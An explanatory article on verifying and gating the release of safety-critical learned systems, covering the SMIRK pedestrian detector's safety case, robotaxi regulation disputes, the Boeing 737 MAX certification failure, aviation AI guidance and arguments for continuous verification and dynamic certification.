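# Continuous verification and pre-deployment gating for safety-critical learned systems

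## What verification establishes and what a release gate decides

A learned system is a machine or program whose behaviour comes at least partly from a model trained on data. Driverless cars use such models to find people in camera images, hospitals use them to read scans, and the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots get almost all their behaviour from training. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its errors can injure or kill people. Someone usually has to approve such a system before it is deployed, and that decision is called a release gate. Continuous verification means repeatedly checking, during operation and after every change, that the safety claims still hold.

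Both matter because a system can pass every test before release and later stop meeting the conditions under which it passed. For example, a manufacturer might update a self-driving car's software or start operating the car in a city with snow. The old test results are still true, but they may no longer apply to the system people are using. Engineers and regulators disagree about what should happen then, and their disagreement is hard to explain without first establishing what a test result shows.

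### Verification and its neighbours

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), an IEEE working group paper, describes verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Validation determines whether those were the right requirements. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes the same distinction between building the system correctly and building the right system. For example, a detector that is required to find 93% of adults on foot passes verification if it does so. If the requirement omits wheelchair users, validation should catch the omission, which more testing against the same requirement would not reveal.

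Machine-learning engineers and software engineers use "validation" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) notes that in machine learning it means the developers' own frequent scoring of a model during training, to tune the training. In software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system serves its intended users. A company that announces a "validated" model could mean either, and the first is a much weaker assurance.

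Certification is an authority's decision. The authority uses verification results as evidence, but it must also decide how much risk to accept, which no measurement can determine. Only some industries and jurisdictions require certification, as the National Academies note; elsewhere the gate may be a company's own review. Monitoring is observation of the system in use, for anomalies and for gradual loss of performance. Someone still has to work out what those observations imply for the earlier results.

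### One result in five parts

Ashmore and colleagues use "verification result" to mean the summary of everything found in verifying a model. A stricter definition is more useful for tracking a result over time, in which a result is a finding that a named version has a stated property, under stated assumptions, on given evidence, at a given date. A driverless car's pedestrian detector, which finds people in camera images, shows why a result needs all five elements.

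*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides unusually full documentation for a detector of this kind. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and assists a human driver, but it has to find people just as a driverless car does. When radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. A second network has learned to reconstruct images like those in the training data. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the software rejects any image with too large a reconstruction error. If the first network finds a pedestrian and the image passes this check and a few common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, the car brakes.

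| Part | SMIRK's pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Version | One trained network of about 7.5 million parameters, with its confidence threshold fixed at 0.448, plus the second network that rejects unfamiliar images |
| Property | Within 80 m, correct detections in at least 93% of images and false ones in at most 0.1%; within 50 m, misses in at most 7% |
| Assumptions | Clear daytime weather; a single-lane rural road with lane markings; a car at no more than 70 km/h and no other traffic; at most one pedestrian, upright, standing still or moving in a straight line at under 15 km/h |
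| Evidence | 208,884 simulated images, showing human figures that the developers had kept out of the training data: correct detections 94.4%, false ones 0.015%, misses 3.2% |
| Date | 2022 |

The property needs exact wording. Another requirement is that in 99% of runs of five consecutive frames, the detector misses a pedestrian within 80 m at most once. In their results, Borg and colleagues apply a looser limit, which allows two or more misses in 3% of runs. The measured figure was 2.3%, which is within the 3% limit but exceeds the 1% allowed by the requirement. The finding that the detector meets every requirement therefore depends on which limit the reader uses.

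Verifying that a car brakes when it should does not establish that it will avoid hitting a pedestrian. In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, SMIRK began braking at the first possible frame every time, as its top-level requirement specifies, but two of the encounters still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 m from the car and ran towards it while it drove at 16 m/s, and braking barely reduced the speed.

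Suppose the same detector were used in a driverless car, although Borg and colleagues insist that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The numbers in the table would still be true of the 2022 network, but they would not describe a retrained version. Driving at dusk would fall outside the assumptions, and so would driving without a human at the wheel. Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian to be highly controllable because the driver can brake, and needless braking to be much harder to control. The second network cut false detections within 80 m from 330 to 23 but raised misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. That may be a reasonable trade-off with a driver present. In a driverless car nobody could catch the extra misses, so the team would have to justify the trade-off again from the start.

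The verification status of an earlier result is whether it still applies to the system now in use, and a result that no longer applies has lapsed. A result can lapse when the system, its surroundings, its use, the requirement or people's knowledge changes. A lapse does not imply a fault, since a retrained network may well be better than the old one even though nobody has shown it yet.

### Why learned systems strain the method

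The usual method starts from a written requirement that engineers can refine until each part of the software has a precise specification. "Recognise pedestrians" is hard to refine this way. Merriam-Webster's dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, excludes people in wheelchairs. Writing "person" instead would include them, but other cases remain unclear. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how labellers of street images separate pedestrians from riders. Someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. By a common convention, so is someone sitting on one at a red light with at least one foot on the ground, but in many images a parked car or the bicycle itself hides the foot. Instruction writers can add rules for hidden feet, but Schwirten and colleagues hold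 that no finite set of rules will cover every case, and a longer rulebook causes new errors because labellers forget parts of it.

Formal language does not help much. Even if a pedestrian is defined as an arrangement of legs, torso, arms and head, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that each of those words needs a definition in terms of pixels, and none is available. Engineers therefore substitute something measurable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method that Borg and colleagues followed, gives the example of a box drawn around each person that is no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. SMIRK's tests divide the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two boxes cover, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a detection.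 Borg and colleagues show a case that scores 0.4 because the box around a real person is too big. The test counts it as a false detection, although a car would be right to brake for that person. This mismatch between the test result and safe behaviour is harmless, but others could cause harm.

In learned systems, training data largely play the role that a specification plays in ordinary software. Ashmore and colleagues write that the data encode the requirements. The National Academies go further, saying that a learned component's specification is a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs produce suitably similar outputs. This assumption can fail in ways that overall accuracy doesn't reveal. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs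 relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

Choices about data also change which people a detector finds. Schwirten and colleagues used a model to estimate how labellers would answer for images of possible pedestrians, then scored each image's ambiguity from 0 (labellers would agree) to 1 (they would split evenly or give up). They trained one detector on a full set of European street images and another on the same set without the most ambiguous cases. The second detector did better on most of the benchmark but worse on heavily hidden people, because the discarded images contained a disproportionate number of them. A team that dropped ambiguous cases to save on labelling costs could therefore make a car worse at detecting people behind parked vans without changing any written requirement.

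Nobody can list in advance every situation that could arise in an open environment such as a street, and Leahy and colleagues conclude that this variety rules out exhaustive testing as the main way to verify autonomous systems. Even a road with no other traffic and never more than one person on it produces many combinations. For such a road, Borg and colleagues described SMIRK's encounters with six variables, such as the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle, and split each into a handful of ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations. They ran 25, chosen so that every pair of values occurred together at least once, which left most combinations of three or more values untested.

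Testing more combinations would not cover situations that are missing from the list altogether. The National Academies warn that novel objects turn up even where a system is supposed to work, so the system needs some way to detect novelty, and engineers need some way to test that ability. SMIRK's tests used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids to stand in for everything that is not a pedestrian. The detector and its second network together rejected every shape in the verification images, but that says little about how they would handle a deer or a fallen motorcycle. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of their negative examples among their main lessons. Any such test assumes that the novelties engineers thought of resemble the ones to come, and the National Academies found that nobody can check this before deployment. Mathematical proofs can establish some narrow properties of neural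 networks, but verification of large networks still relies mostly on tests.

### Safety cases and operating domains

Because test scores leave so much open, engineers in several industries include them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. SMIRK's safety case rests on 34 documents and data sets, including the requirements, training images and test logs, and covers only a single component in an artificially easy setting. A safety case still has a practical advantage over a score alone, because a critic can see which claim a piece of evidence supports and therefore what else is in doubt if that evidence proves unreliable.

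The given environment is the operating domain, the conditions of use for which a system is claimed to be safe. The car industry calls this the operational design domain. It can restrict weather, place, time of day, speed and type of road, and it is engineers' main tool for narrowing an open environment to something they can test. The environment is still open within those limits, because unplanned events can happen there, such as a deer stepping onto a sunny rural road.

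A car with a restricted operating domain must also detect when it has left that domain. The National Academies describe a car that may drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. It could take its position from satellites and use cameras to check for fog or rain. If the camera check relies on a learned model, that model will sometimes be wrong, and the safety claim then depends on an uncertain boundary. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through an example for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its operating domain. Engineers can monitor one of the supporting claims in service by measuring the share of snowfalls the truck's sensors miss. If that share rises above its threshold, the engineers may find that they set the threshold badly or that the trucks are continuing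 to drive through heavy snow.

### Which check carries the permission

As the trucks show, a safety case written for a release gate can contain claims that can be tested only in operation. The two kinds of check are easy to combine, and current practice does so. On 24 June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that a system poses no unreasonable risk, then continuously monitor and report its performance after deployment. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained that the draft would require manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant occurrences and use what they learned to refine their list of hazards. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*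 (2020) had already described a readiness review before release, followed by monitoring to check whether the cars were meeting the metrics used to approve them.

Which check should determine whether a system may be used is still disputed. A duty to monitor and report does not by itself establish who must stop the cars, or when. The effect of the choice is clearest when evidence is out of date but nothing bad has happened, for example when an update has replaced the pedestrian detector, nobody has repeated the tests, and the crash figures are flat. If permission rests on the release decision, the cars keep driving until someone finds grounds to withdraw it, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants them stopped. If permission depends on a current verification result, it lapses when that result does, and the operator must verify the system again to regain it. Under a third arrangement,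 a predetermined change control plan, the regulator approves specified future changes in advance, together with the method for testing them. Permission continues if an update fits the plan and passes its tests, and any other update goes back to the regulator.

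## The case for deciding safety before release

Defenders of a strict release gate want companies to have to prove that a system is safe before it puts anyone at risk. Aircraft and new medicines are already held to this rule. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends mandatory testing and certification for AI systems that act in the physical world, which would extend the rule to robots and driverless cars.

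Traditional safety engineering is consistent with a pre-deployment gate. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020), engineers traditionally assume that the first unit they deploy is safe enough for mass production and will stay that way without further changes, apart from recalls. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer and the primary author of the UL 4600 standard on autonomous vehicle safety, doubts that driverless cars can meet this assumption, but he also persistently criticizes companies that put them on the road too early. These views are compatible because most arguments for a gate concern who is harmed by a premature release and who could have prevented it.

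### Harm, consent and leverage

A car's safety should be decided before release because deaths are irreversible, while a delayed car can still be released later. The risk is larger when the whole fleet runs the same version of the software, since any defect is present in every car at once. Proposals to gate the release of the most capable general-purpose AI models rest on the same reasoning.

The argument for deciding safety before release is stronger for larger fleets. Koopman (2023) told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that human drivers average about one death per 100 million miles. Suppose a robotaxi drives 60,000 miles a year and is ten times as deadly as a human driver. Ten such cars would kill 0.06 people a year on average. Ten thousand would kill 60, where human drivers would have killed 6. Most of the irreversible harm therefore follows from the decision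 to scale up, so a gate matters more before scaling up than before a ten-car pilot. A pilot without deaths is also poor evidence for scaling up, because ten cars this dangerous would probably kill nobody for years.

Testing on public roads also raises a problem of consent. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who agree to take part and can leave, pedestrians who cross in front of a prototype have not agreed to anything. Koopman, in *Tesla's Autonomous Vehicle Testing Makes Everyone a Crash Test Dummy*, calls road users unwitting test subjects who can opt out only by staying at home. *Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022) adds that people can hardly consent to a risk without clear safety records. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* gives the natural reply that society already lets teenagers learn to drive on public roads, at first with an adult beside them, so what matters is how much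 risk the cars add.

That reply answers a demand for individual consent, which nobody could collect from a whole street and which would rule out ordinary cars too. It is weaker against a demand for public consent, because learner drivers practise under rules that legislatures made, and a gate would put prototypes under similar control. The road-safety institute SWOV reports that the Dutch vehicle authority allows a self-driving car on public roads only after a test procedure, and that each exemption covers a single trial.

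Public consent does not determine how much evidence a company must produce. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, start from the protections given to medical test subjects but reject onerous pre-release testing. They ask for public reporting of adverse events, informed-consent practices and rules for ending an experiment. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) accepts that companies must test on public streets at some risk to others, and would require them to publish detailed safety data in return.

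A regulator has more leverage before launch, when the company needs its approval and has no customers to disappoint. After launch, a suspension strands riders and costs the company revenue, and the regulator has to justify these visible losses by citing a harm that may not have happened yet. Koopman testified that recalls in the United States often come after significant harm, and that frequent software updates will overwhelm regulators' ability to manage safety through recalls.

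Austin, Texas, had no pre-deployment gate when Tesla prepared to launch its robotaxi service in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the city could not require Tesla to provide information before the launch. Local members of the state legislature then asked Tesla to wait until 1 September, when a new law would require state authorisation to operate without a driver. In *Tesla Robotaxi Deployment in Austin*, Koopman found it hard to believe that Tesla would wait for a mere request. The service launched on 22 June, according to Koopman's newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*.

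Neither the city nor the individual legislators had power over the launch, so the episode mostly shows the problem with having no authority. A regulator that can suspend a permit still has real leverage after release, but it would have to use that power against an operating business, and defenders of a pre-deployment gate expect it to hesitate.

A yes-or-no decision also makes clear who is responsible, since it leaves a record of who approved which version on what evidence. Once a system is in operation, there may never be a point at which anyone decides to keep it running. But a gate can blur responsibility, because a company may use its approval as a defence in court, and an authority that approved a product has a reason to stand by it. Another way to assign responsibility, described in Koopman's testimony, is to give the manufacturer of a computer driver the same duty of care to other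 road users that a human driver has. This approach would work with or without a gate.

The last argument is that a promise to monitor can become an excuse for doing less safety work before release. Finding defects before release costs money when there is no revenue, and a company that expects to patch its cars later has less reason to look for them. Koopman and Wagner warn that developers should not set low initial safety goals in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs. Nor should developers deploy a car they suspect is unacceptably dangerous and wait for several fatal crashes before acting. The warning carries some weight because Koopman and Wagner also want companies to rely heavily on data from operation.

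### Koopman's objections to the public test track

Koopman accepts road testing with a competent human supervisor in the car. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) ask developers for a safety case showing that this supervisor is alert and able to respond when the automation fails. Supervision gets harder as the automation improves, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention. A prototype that fails once a week may therefore be more dangerous to supervise than one that fails every hour.

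In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Koopman's *Crash Test Dummy* article attributes the death more to a company culture that put collecting data above public safety than to the inattentive test driver. Lessons from the crash went into SAE J3018, an industry standard for testing prototypes on roads. When Koopman wrote the article, no company would pledge to follow the standard, and Tesla had more than 10,000 customers trying out its "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads without the training that professional test drivers receive.

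Koopman considers taking the human driver out of the car to be the real release. After that, any mistake can cause a crash, whether the company calls the trip a test or a service. A company therefore cannot justify removing the driver by saying it needs to find out whether doing so is safe.

His sharpest criticism concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company. From September 2025, people in Atlanta and then Austin reported that its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Waymo issued a fix in November and a recall in December. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that another Waymo car passed a bus that was loading pupils in Austin on 12 January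 2026.

Waymo answered that its cars had twelve times fewer pedestrian-injury crashes than human benchmarks and that its software update had materially improved performance. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, replied that the company was gambling with children's lives and "it is not their gamble to make". He holds that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in each situation, so a good average does not excuse doing worse in one of them. He also points out that Waymo drove most of its 100 million-plus miles with other software versions. If an update caused the school bus problem, as he suspects but could not establish, the earlier record was no longer a sound basis for running the current version near children.

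Koopman's comparison with human drivers is weaker because it doesn't adjust for how much each car drives. He compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars with some 7,000 by human drivers in an area of roughly 700,000 residents, and estimates that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse. A robotaxi spends much more of the day driving than a private car does, so counting violations per mile, or better, per school bus encountered, would narrow the gap, possibly by a lot.

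He proposed that Waymo exclude stopped school buses from its operating domain until it could prove to the school districts that it had solved the problem. This modest remedy would add a release gate for a single situation while the rest of the service continued. In 2023 he had made a similarly modest request of Congress, that companies certify for themselves that they met the industry's own safety standards rather than seek government approval.

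### How civil aviation combines a gate with later duties

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner must first obtain a type certificate, the aviation authority's finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The manufacturer and the authority agree on how to show that the design meets each rule, and the manufacturer then supplies analyses and the results of ground and flight tests. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the checking to approved employees of the manufacturer. The authority approves production separately, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before it may carry passengers.

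In the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe explains what deciding safety before release involves for software. Engineers analyse the hazards and trace each development step back to that analysis and to the requirements. For the most critical software, tests must produce every possible outcome of each decision in the code and of each condition within a decision. Engineers repeat the safety analyses whenever they change the system.

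After certification, manufacturers and airlines take on a second set of duties, called continued airworthiness. Both must report specified kinds of failure, and airlines must maintain their aircraft under approved programmes. When the authority finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same type are likely to share, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or restrict the aircraft. In an emergency, the directive can take effect at once. Permission to fly still depends on the original certificate, but the authority can add conditions at any time.

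### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within about two years, and both crashes involved a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was conventional software that followed rules written by engineers and learned nothing from data, so the case is evidence about pre-deployment gating but not about the special difficulties of neural networks.

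MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The version Boeing first assessed could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees and acted only when the aircraft was also pulling a high g-force. After flight tests in 2016 revealed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removing the g-force condition there and raising the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could then activate MCAS repeatedly.

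Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing this change. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. The aircraft entered service with a different version of MCAS from the one described in the verification result. In October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, the same failure occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

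One reading is that the gate was too weak. Aviation practice already called for a safety analysis after every change, and a stricter authority would have withheld the certificate until the assessment matched the final design. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command. US accident investigators found that it had not tested this assumption against the many simultaneous alerts a failed sensor would produce. Better pre-release work could have caught both problems without data from passenger flights.

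Aviation already had continuing checks, which counts against the other reading, that safety needed such checks rather than a single gate. The checks did give a warning. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews how to respond. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

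The first reading fits the evidence better, with one amendment. The decisive failure came when the design changed and the approval process did not account for the change. A rule that a safety assessment lapses when the assessed function changes would have stopped the aircraft before release. Advocates of continuous verification want that rule too, but it needs no monitoring in service. The months between the crashes are evidence against relying on pre-release approval alone, and equally against expecting monitoring to save lives when the people who receive the warning decide to wait. The FAA cleared the aircraft to return in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event.

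### What aviation authorities now ask of learned components

Aviation's method depends on precise specifications, which learned components often lack. Coverage tests also lose their value, because, as Goodloe observes, testers can easily find inputs that activate every neuron in a network but learn little from this about whether it works. He advises using learned components first where engineers can state the right answer precisely. Collision avoidance qualifies because engineers also know how to build it conventionally and can check the network against that knowledge. Engineers can likewise set firm limits for a learned autopilot, such as a boundary it must not cross.

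In the United States, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires evidence that AI is safe before it is used in aviation. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile. The roadmap also places responsibility on the system designer and the AI developer. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* reports that the FAA prefers to work through concrete uses one at a time instead of writing rules for every possibility in advance.

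The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started with a general framework. On 10 November 2025, it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to maintain aviation's current level of safety. The specifications cover transparency, human oversight and safety over the life cycle, whatever the underlying technology (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). A second proposal, due in 2026, would extend the framework to the rules for each branch of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) again described its approach as risk-based and life-cycle oriented.

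Freezing a component before it enters service makes a gate workable, because the authority then knows exactly what it is approving. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) limits its analysis to models that finish learning before the system enters service. However, a frozen model cannot adjust when the world around it changes, and every retraining is a design change that someone has to assess.

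### Objections and replies

Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to prepare for the test rather than for real driving. The World Economic Forum's *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test* (2018) carried a proposal to put human drivers and driving software through the same scenarios and certify any software that did at least as well as the humans. Koopman and Wagner object that no predetermined test measures common sense in a novel situation. Human driving tests don't measure it either, but examiners can presume it from a candidate's age and supervised practice, and nobody knows what would justify the same presumption for software. Developers might also train on the test scenarios, by mistake or to save effort.

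Defenders of pre-release testing can propose a more limited test. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, suggests road tests for high-risk behaviour such as stopping for school buses and red lights. Passing would not prove a car safe, but the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road. If a car that had passed later broke the same rule in traffic, regulators would also have a clearer basis for a recall. This reply is good but limited, because most of the safety case must still rest on other evidence.

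Companies can also avoid a gate by changing how they operate. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Robotaxi Tech Is So Revolutionary* reported that when the Texas authorisation law took effect, Tesla moved its safety monitor into the driver's seat, which made that person the legal driver and avoided the new requirements. The law arguably worked, because critics had wanted a human in the driver's seat, though Jalopnik treated the move as a dodge.

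The objection that delay causes deaths is harder to answer. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that faster adoption of autonomous vehicles would save tens of thousands of lives each year. Deaths from delay are as irreversible as deaths from premature release, which removes much of the asymmetry behind the first argument for a gate. When a reader raised this trade-off, Koopman replied that nobody will know the net effect at scale for years. Koopman and Widen add that a lower overall death rate is not enough if the cars shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently.

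The harm from delay also depends on fleet size. With the mileage assumed earlier, ten robotaxis with half the human death rate would save 0.003 lives a year, so delaying a pilot by a few months would forgo almost no lives directly, though it may postpone everything that follows. Ten thousand such cars would save 3 lives a year. Delay therefore does the most harm with large fleets, where a bad release would also do the most harm, and the right choice there depends on how good the evidence is. If a company has strong results for the version it wants to deploy, holding it back for certainty is hard to defend. But if the evidence comes from other versions or easier cities, Slotkin's estimate assumes the safety benefit that is in dispute.

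Some safety gates would block release indefinitely. RAND (2017) told Congress that nobody had a proven, practical way to test autonomous vehicles' safety before widespread use, and Koopman and Wagner describe the resulting circular problem, in which uncertainty blocks deployment but only deployment can resolve it. They propose requiring sound engineering, a strong safety culture, a firm commitment to learn from operation, and evidence that the expected risk is acceptable. A defender of gates can accept this, but must then admit that the release decision rests partly on a prediction of how the company will behave afterwards.

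The remaining objection is that approval at a gate covers only one version at one time. The National Academies conclude that a system in an open environment must keep adapting, with engineers collecting data on each new kind of object and retraining the system to handle it. Defenders of gating can answer that every new version should go back through the gate, as happens in aviation in principle. But Koopman and Wagner think that repeating full-scale road trials for each periodic update would probably be too expensive. A slow review is also dangerous, because the cars keep a known defect while the fix waits for approval. Reviewing new versions doesn't help when the streets change and the software stays the same, because the company has nothing to submit. The authority will then learn of the problem only if someone is monitoring the cars in service.

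## The case for verifying throughout operation

A release gate works worst when the approved software stays the same and the world around it changes. Advocates of continuous verification start from that situation. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A verification result rests on assumptions.
2. In an open environment, some of those assumptions will fail or prove incomplete.
3. The original evidence often doesn't reveal the failure.
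4. Permission to operate should therefore depend on evidence that someone keeps renewing.

In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of three US research workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing the sequence of designing, verifying and deploying. Engineers would instead "provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions" and keep revising the design. Systems would still need verification before deployment. Leahy and colleagues, who expect environments to change after release, insist that engineers must be able to verify autonomous systems before they enter daily life. Advocates of continuous verification and advocates of pre-deployment gating disagree about how long approval to operate should last.

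### How far the premises hold

Safety results depend on assumptions. SMIRK's results assumed clear daylight and at most one pedestrian. Topcu and colleagues add that a safety argument is useful only in the context of the faults and attacks that engineers had in mind. Mathematical proof does not remove the problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a neural network turns camera images into a list of objects and other software reasons about the list. If the network leaves out a pedestrian, the car can hit that person even if the reasoning is formally correct.

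Some assumptions will plausibly fail too, but how soon depends on the system. Suppose a result rests on ten independent assumptions, each with a 98% chance of holding through any given year. The chance that all ten hold is about 82% for one year and 13% for ten years. Engineers can improve those odds by narrowing the operating domain. A shuttle that spends one month on a closed site may never break an assumption, but a robotaxi fleet that works on public streets for years almost certainly will. Leahy and colleagues point out that the system can change its own environment, so even a well-surveyed street may change after deployment.

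A failed assumption is not always dangerous, however. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a shift in the inputs a system receives. The system may still be operating safely, but engineers can no longer rely on the test data they used to set a safety threshold. The premise therefore establishes only that results will stop being valid, not that people will get hurt.

### Five causes of lapse

An assessment can lapse when the system changes, as it did when Boeing strengthened MCAS after assessing it. Retraining a neural network can be harder to assess, because it may alter millions of parameters at once, none of which has a meaning an engineer can review.

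A system's surroundings can change after it is deployed, even if the system stays the same. Suppose a scooter-hire company opens in a town where a car with SMIRK's detector already drives. A scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian but may travel at 25 km/h, and SMIRK's results covered people moving at under 15 km/h. Those results would no longer cover everyone the car encounters.

A company can also change how a system is used by taking it to a new place or giving it a new job. By early 2026, Waymo had opened its robotaxi service to the public in ten US cities and planned to add London later in the year (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). Waymo would presumably adapt its software for London, but even if the software stayed the same, results from Phoenix would not cover a city where traffic keeps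 to the left.

The requirement can change too. If a regulator extended a pedestrian detector's requirement to people in wheelchairs, the old result for adults on foot would still be true but no longer enough. Operation often prompts such revisions. Zheng and colleagues treat it as an open research question how specifications should change when deployment reveals conditions nobody had considered.

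Finally, people may learn of a flaw or an attack that was possible all along. Topcu and colleagues report that researchers found security vulnerabilities in the large image-processing libraries that machine-learning software relies on. An attacker could use them to alter incoming sensor data or run their own code on the system. The affected systems were already vulnerable before the discovery, but afterward engineers could no longer assume that the libraries were sound. Repairing the libraries then changes the system, which is another reason to verify it again.

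A rule that sends every new version back for approval covers changes to the system itself, but it misses changes in the surroundings, the use, the requirement or people's knowledge, because those don't alter the software.

### Who can see the lapse

These cases also show that advocates can overstate how hard a lapse is to notice. A company knows when it has updated its software or entered a new city, and regulators publish new requirements. The company can catch these lapses without sensors if it keeps good records and assigns someone to compare each change with the old assumptions. However, the company may know about a change that the authority does not, as happened with MCAS.

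Changed surroundings and undiscovered flaws involve no company decision that could serve as a warning. SMIRK's 2022 test logs, for example, would be the same whether or not scooters had since arrived. Finding such problems requires new observations, and the argument for continuing checks is strongest here. Whether the available monitoring methods can detect such changes in time is a separate question.

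Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on two more conditions. First, someone must be able to renew the evidence at a tolerable cost and before people are harmed. If only crashes can supply new evidence, people will be hurt before it is renewed. Second, stopping the system must do less harm than running it on old evidence. If a hospital switched off a scan-reading model whenever its evidence lapsed, patients might wait longer for a diagnosis, and some could be worse off than if the hospital had kept using the model with slightly outdated evidence.

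Even a generous safety margin at release is not enough without verification during operation. The margin helps against gradual decline, since a detector that needs to find 93% of pedestrians and finds 99% can lose some accuracy and still meet the requirement. But it gives little protection against a scooter the detector has never seen or an attack that disables the camera.

The conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that a system must stop as soon as any assumption fails. A more defensible version would give the operator a fixed period to reverify the system or restrict its use. That period would be short, or zero, if the failed assumption affects a claim about the system killing people.

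### Dynamic certification

If permission can lapse, regulators have to decide how much of it lapses at once. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose certifying pairs of a use and a context, and revising the list of permitted pairs as evidence comes in. A drone might have permission to deliver parcels in a suburb but not in a city centre. If it proved unsafe in one kind of suburb, the operator would lose permission to deliver there but keep its other permissions. Koopman's proposal that Waymo exclude stopped school buses from its operating domain works in much the same way.

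The engineers begin with a four-part model of the system: its modules and what each does, the contexts in which it should work, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the environmental variations it must tolerate. They can revise any of these later, whereas ordinary certification usually treats the design as fixed and determines only where people may use the system.

Testing has three stages. In early-phase testing, engineers use a laboratory or other controlled setting to check that the modules work together as intended and to build models for further tests. In transitional testing, they put the system into real environments under close control and seek out hard situations to find where it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system is heavily monitored but restricted only by its certified pairs. Engineers measure its reliability and check whether its built-in definition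 of success matches its users' definition, since a mismatch often appears only when untrained people start using the system.

A project can move between the stages in either direction, so engineers may return to the laboratory if confirmatory testing produces an unexpected result. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this to how the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a medicine for limited uses, then widens the approval as further studies support it. They concede that the agency's procedures would not transfer directly to software.

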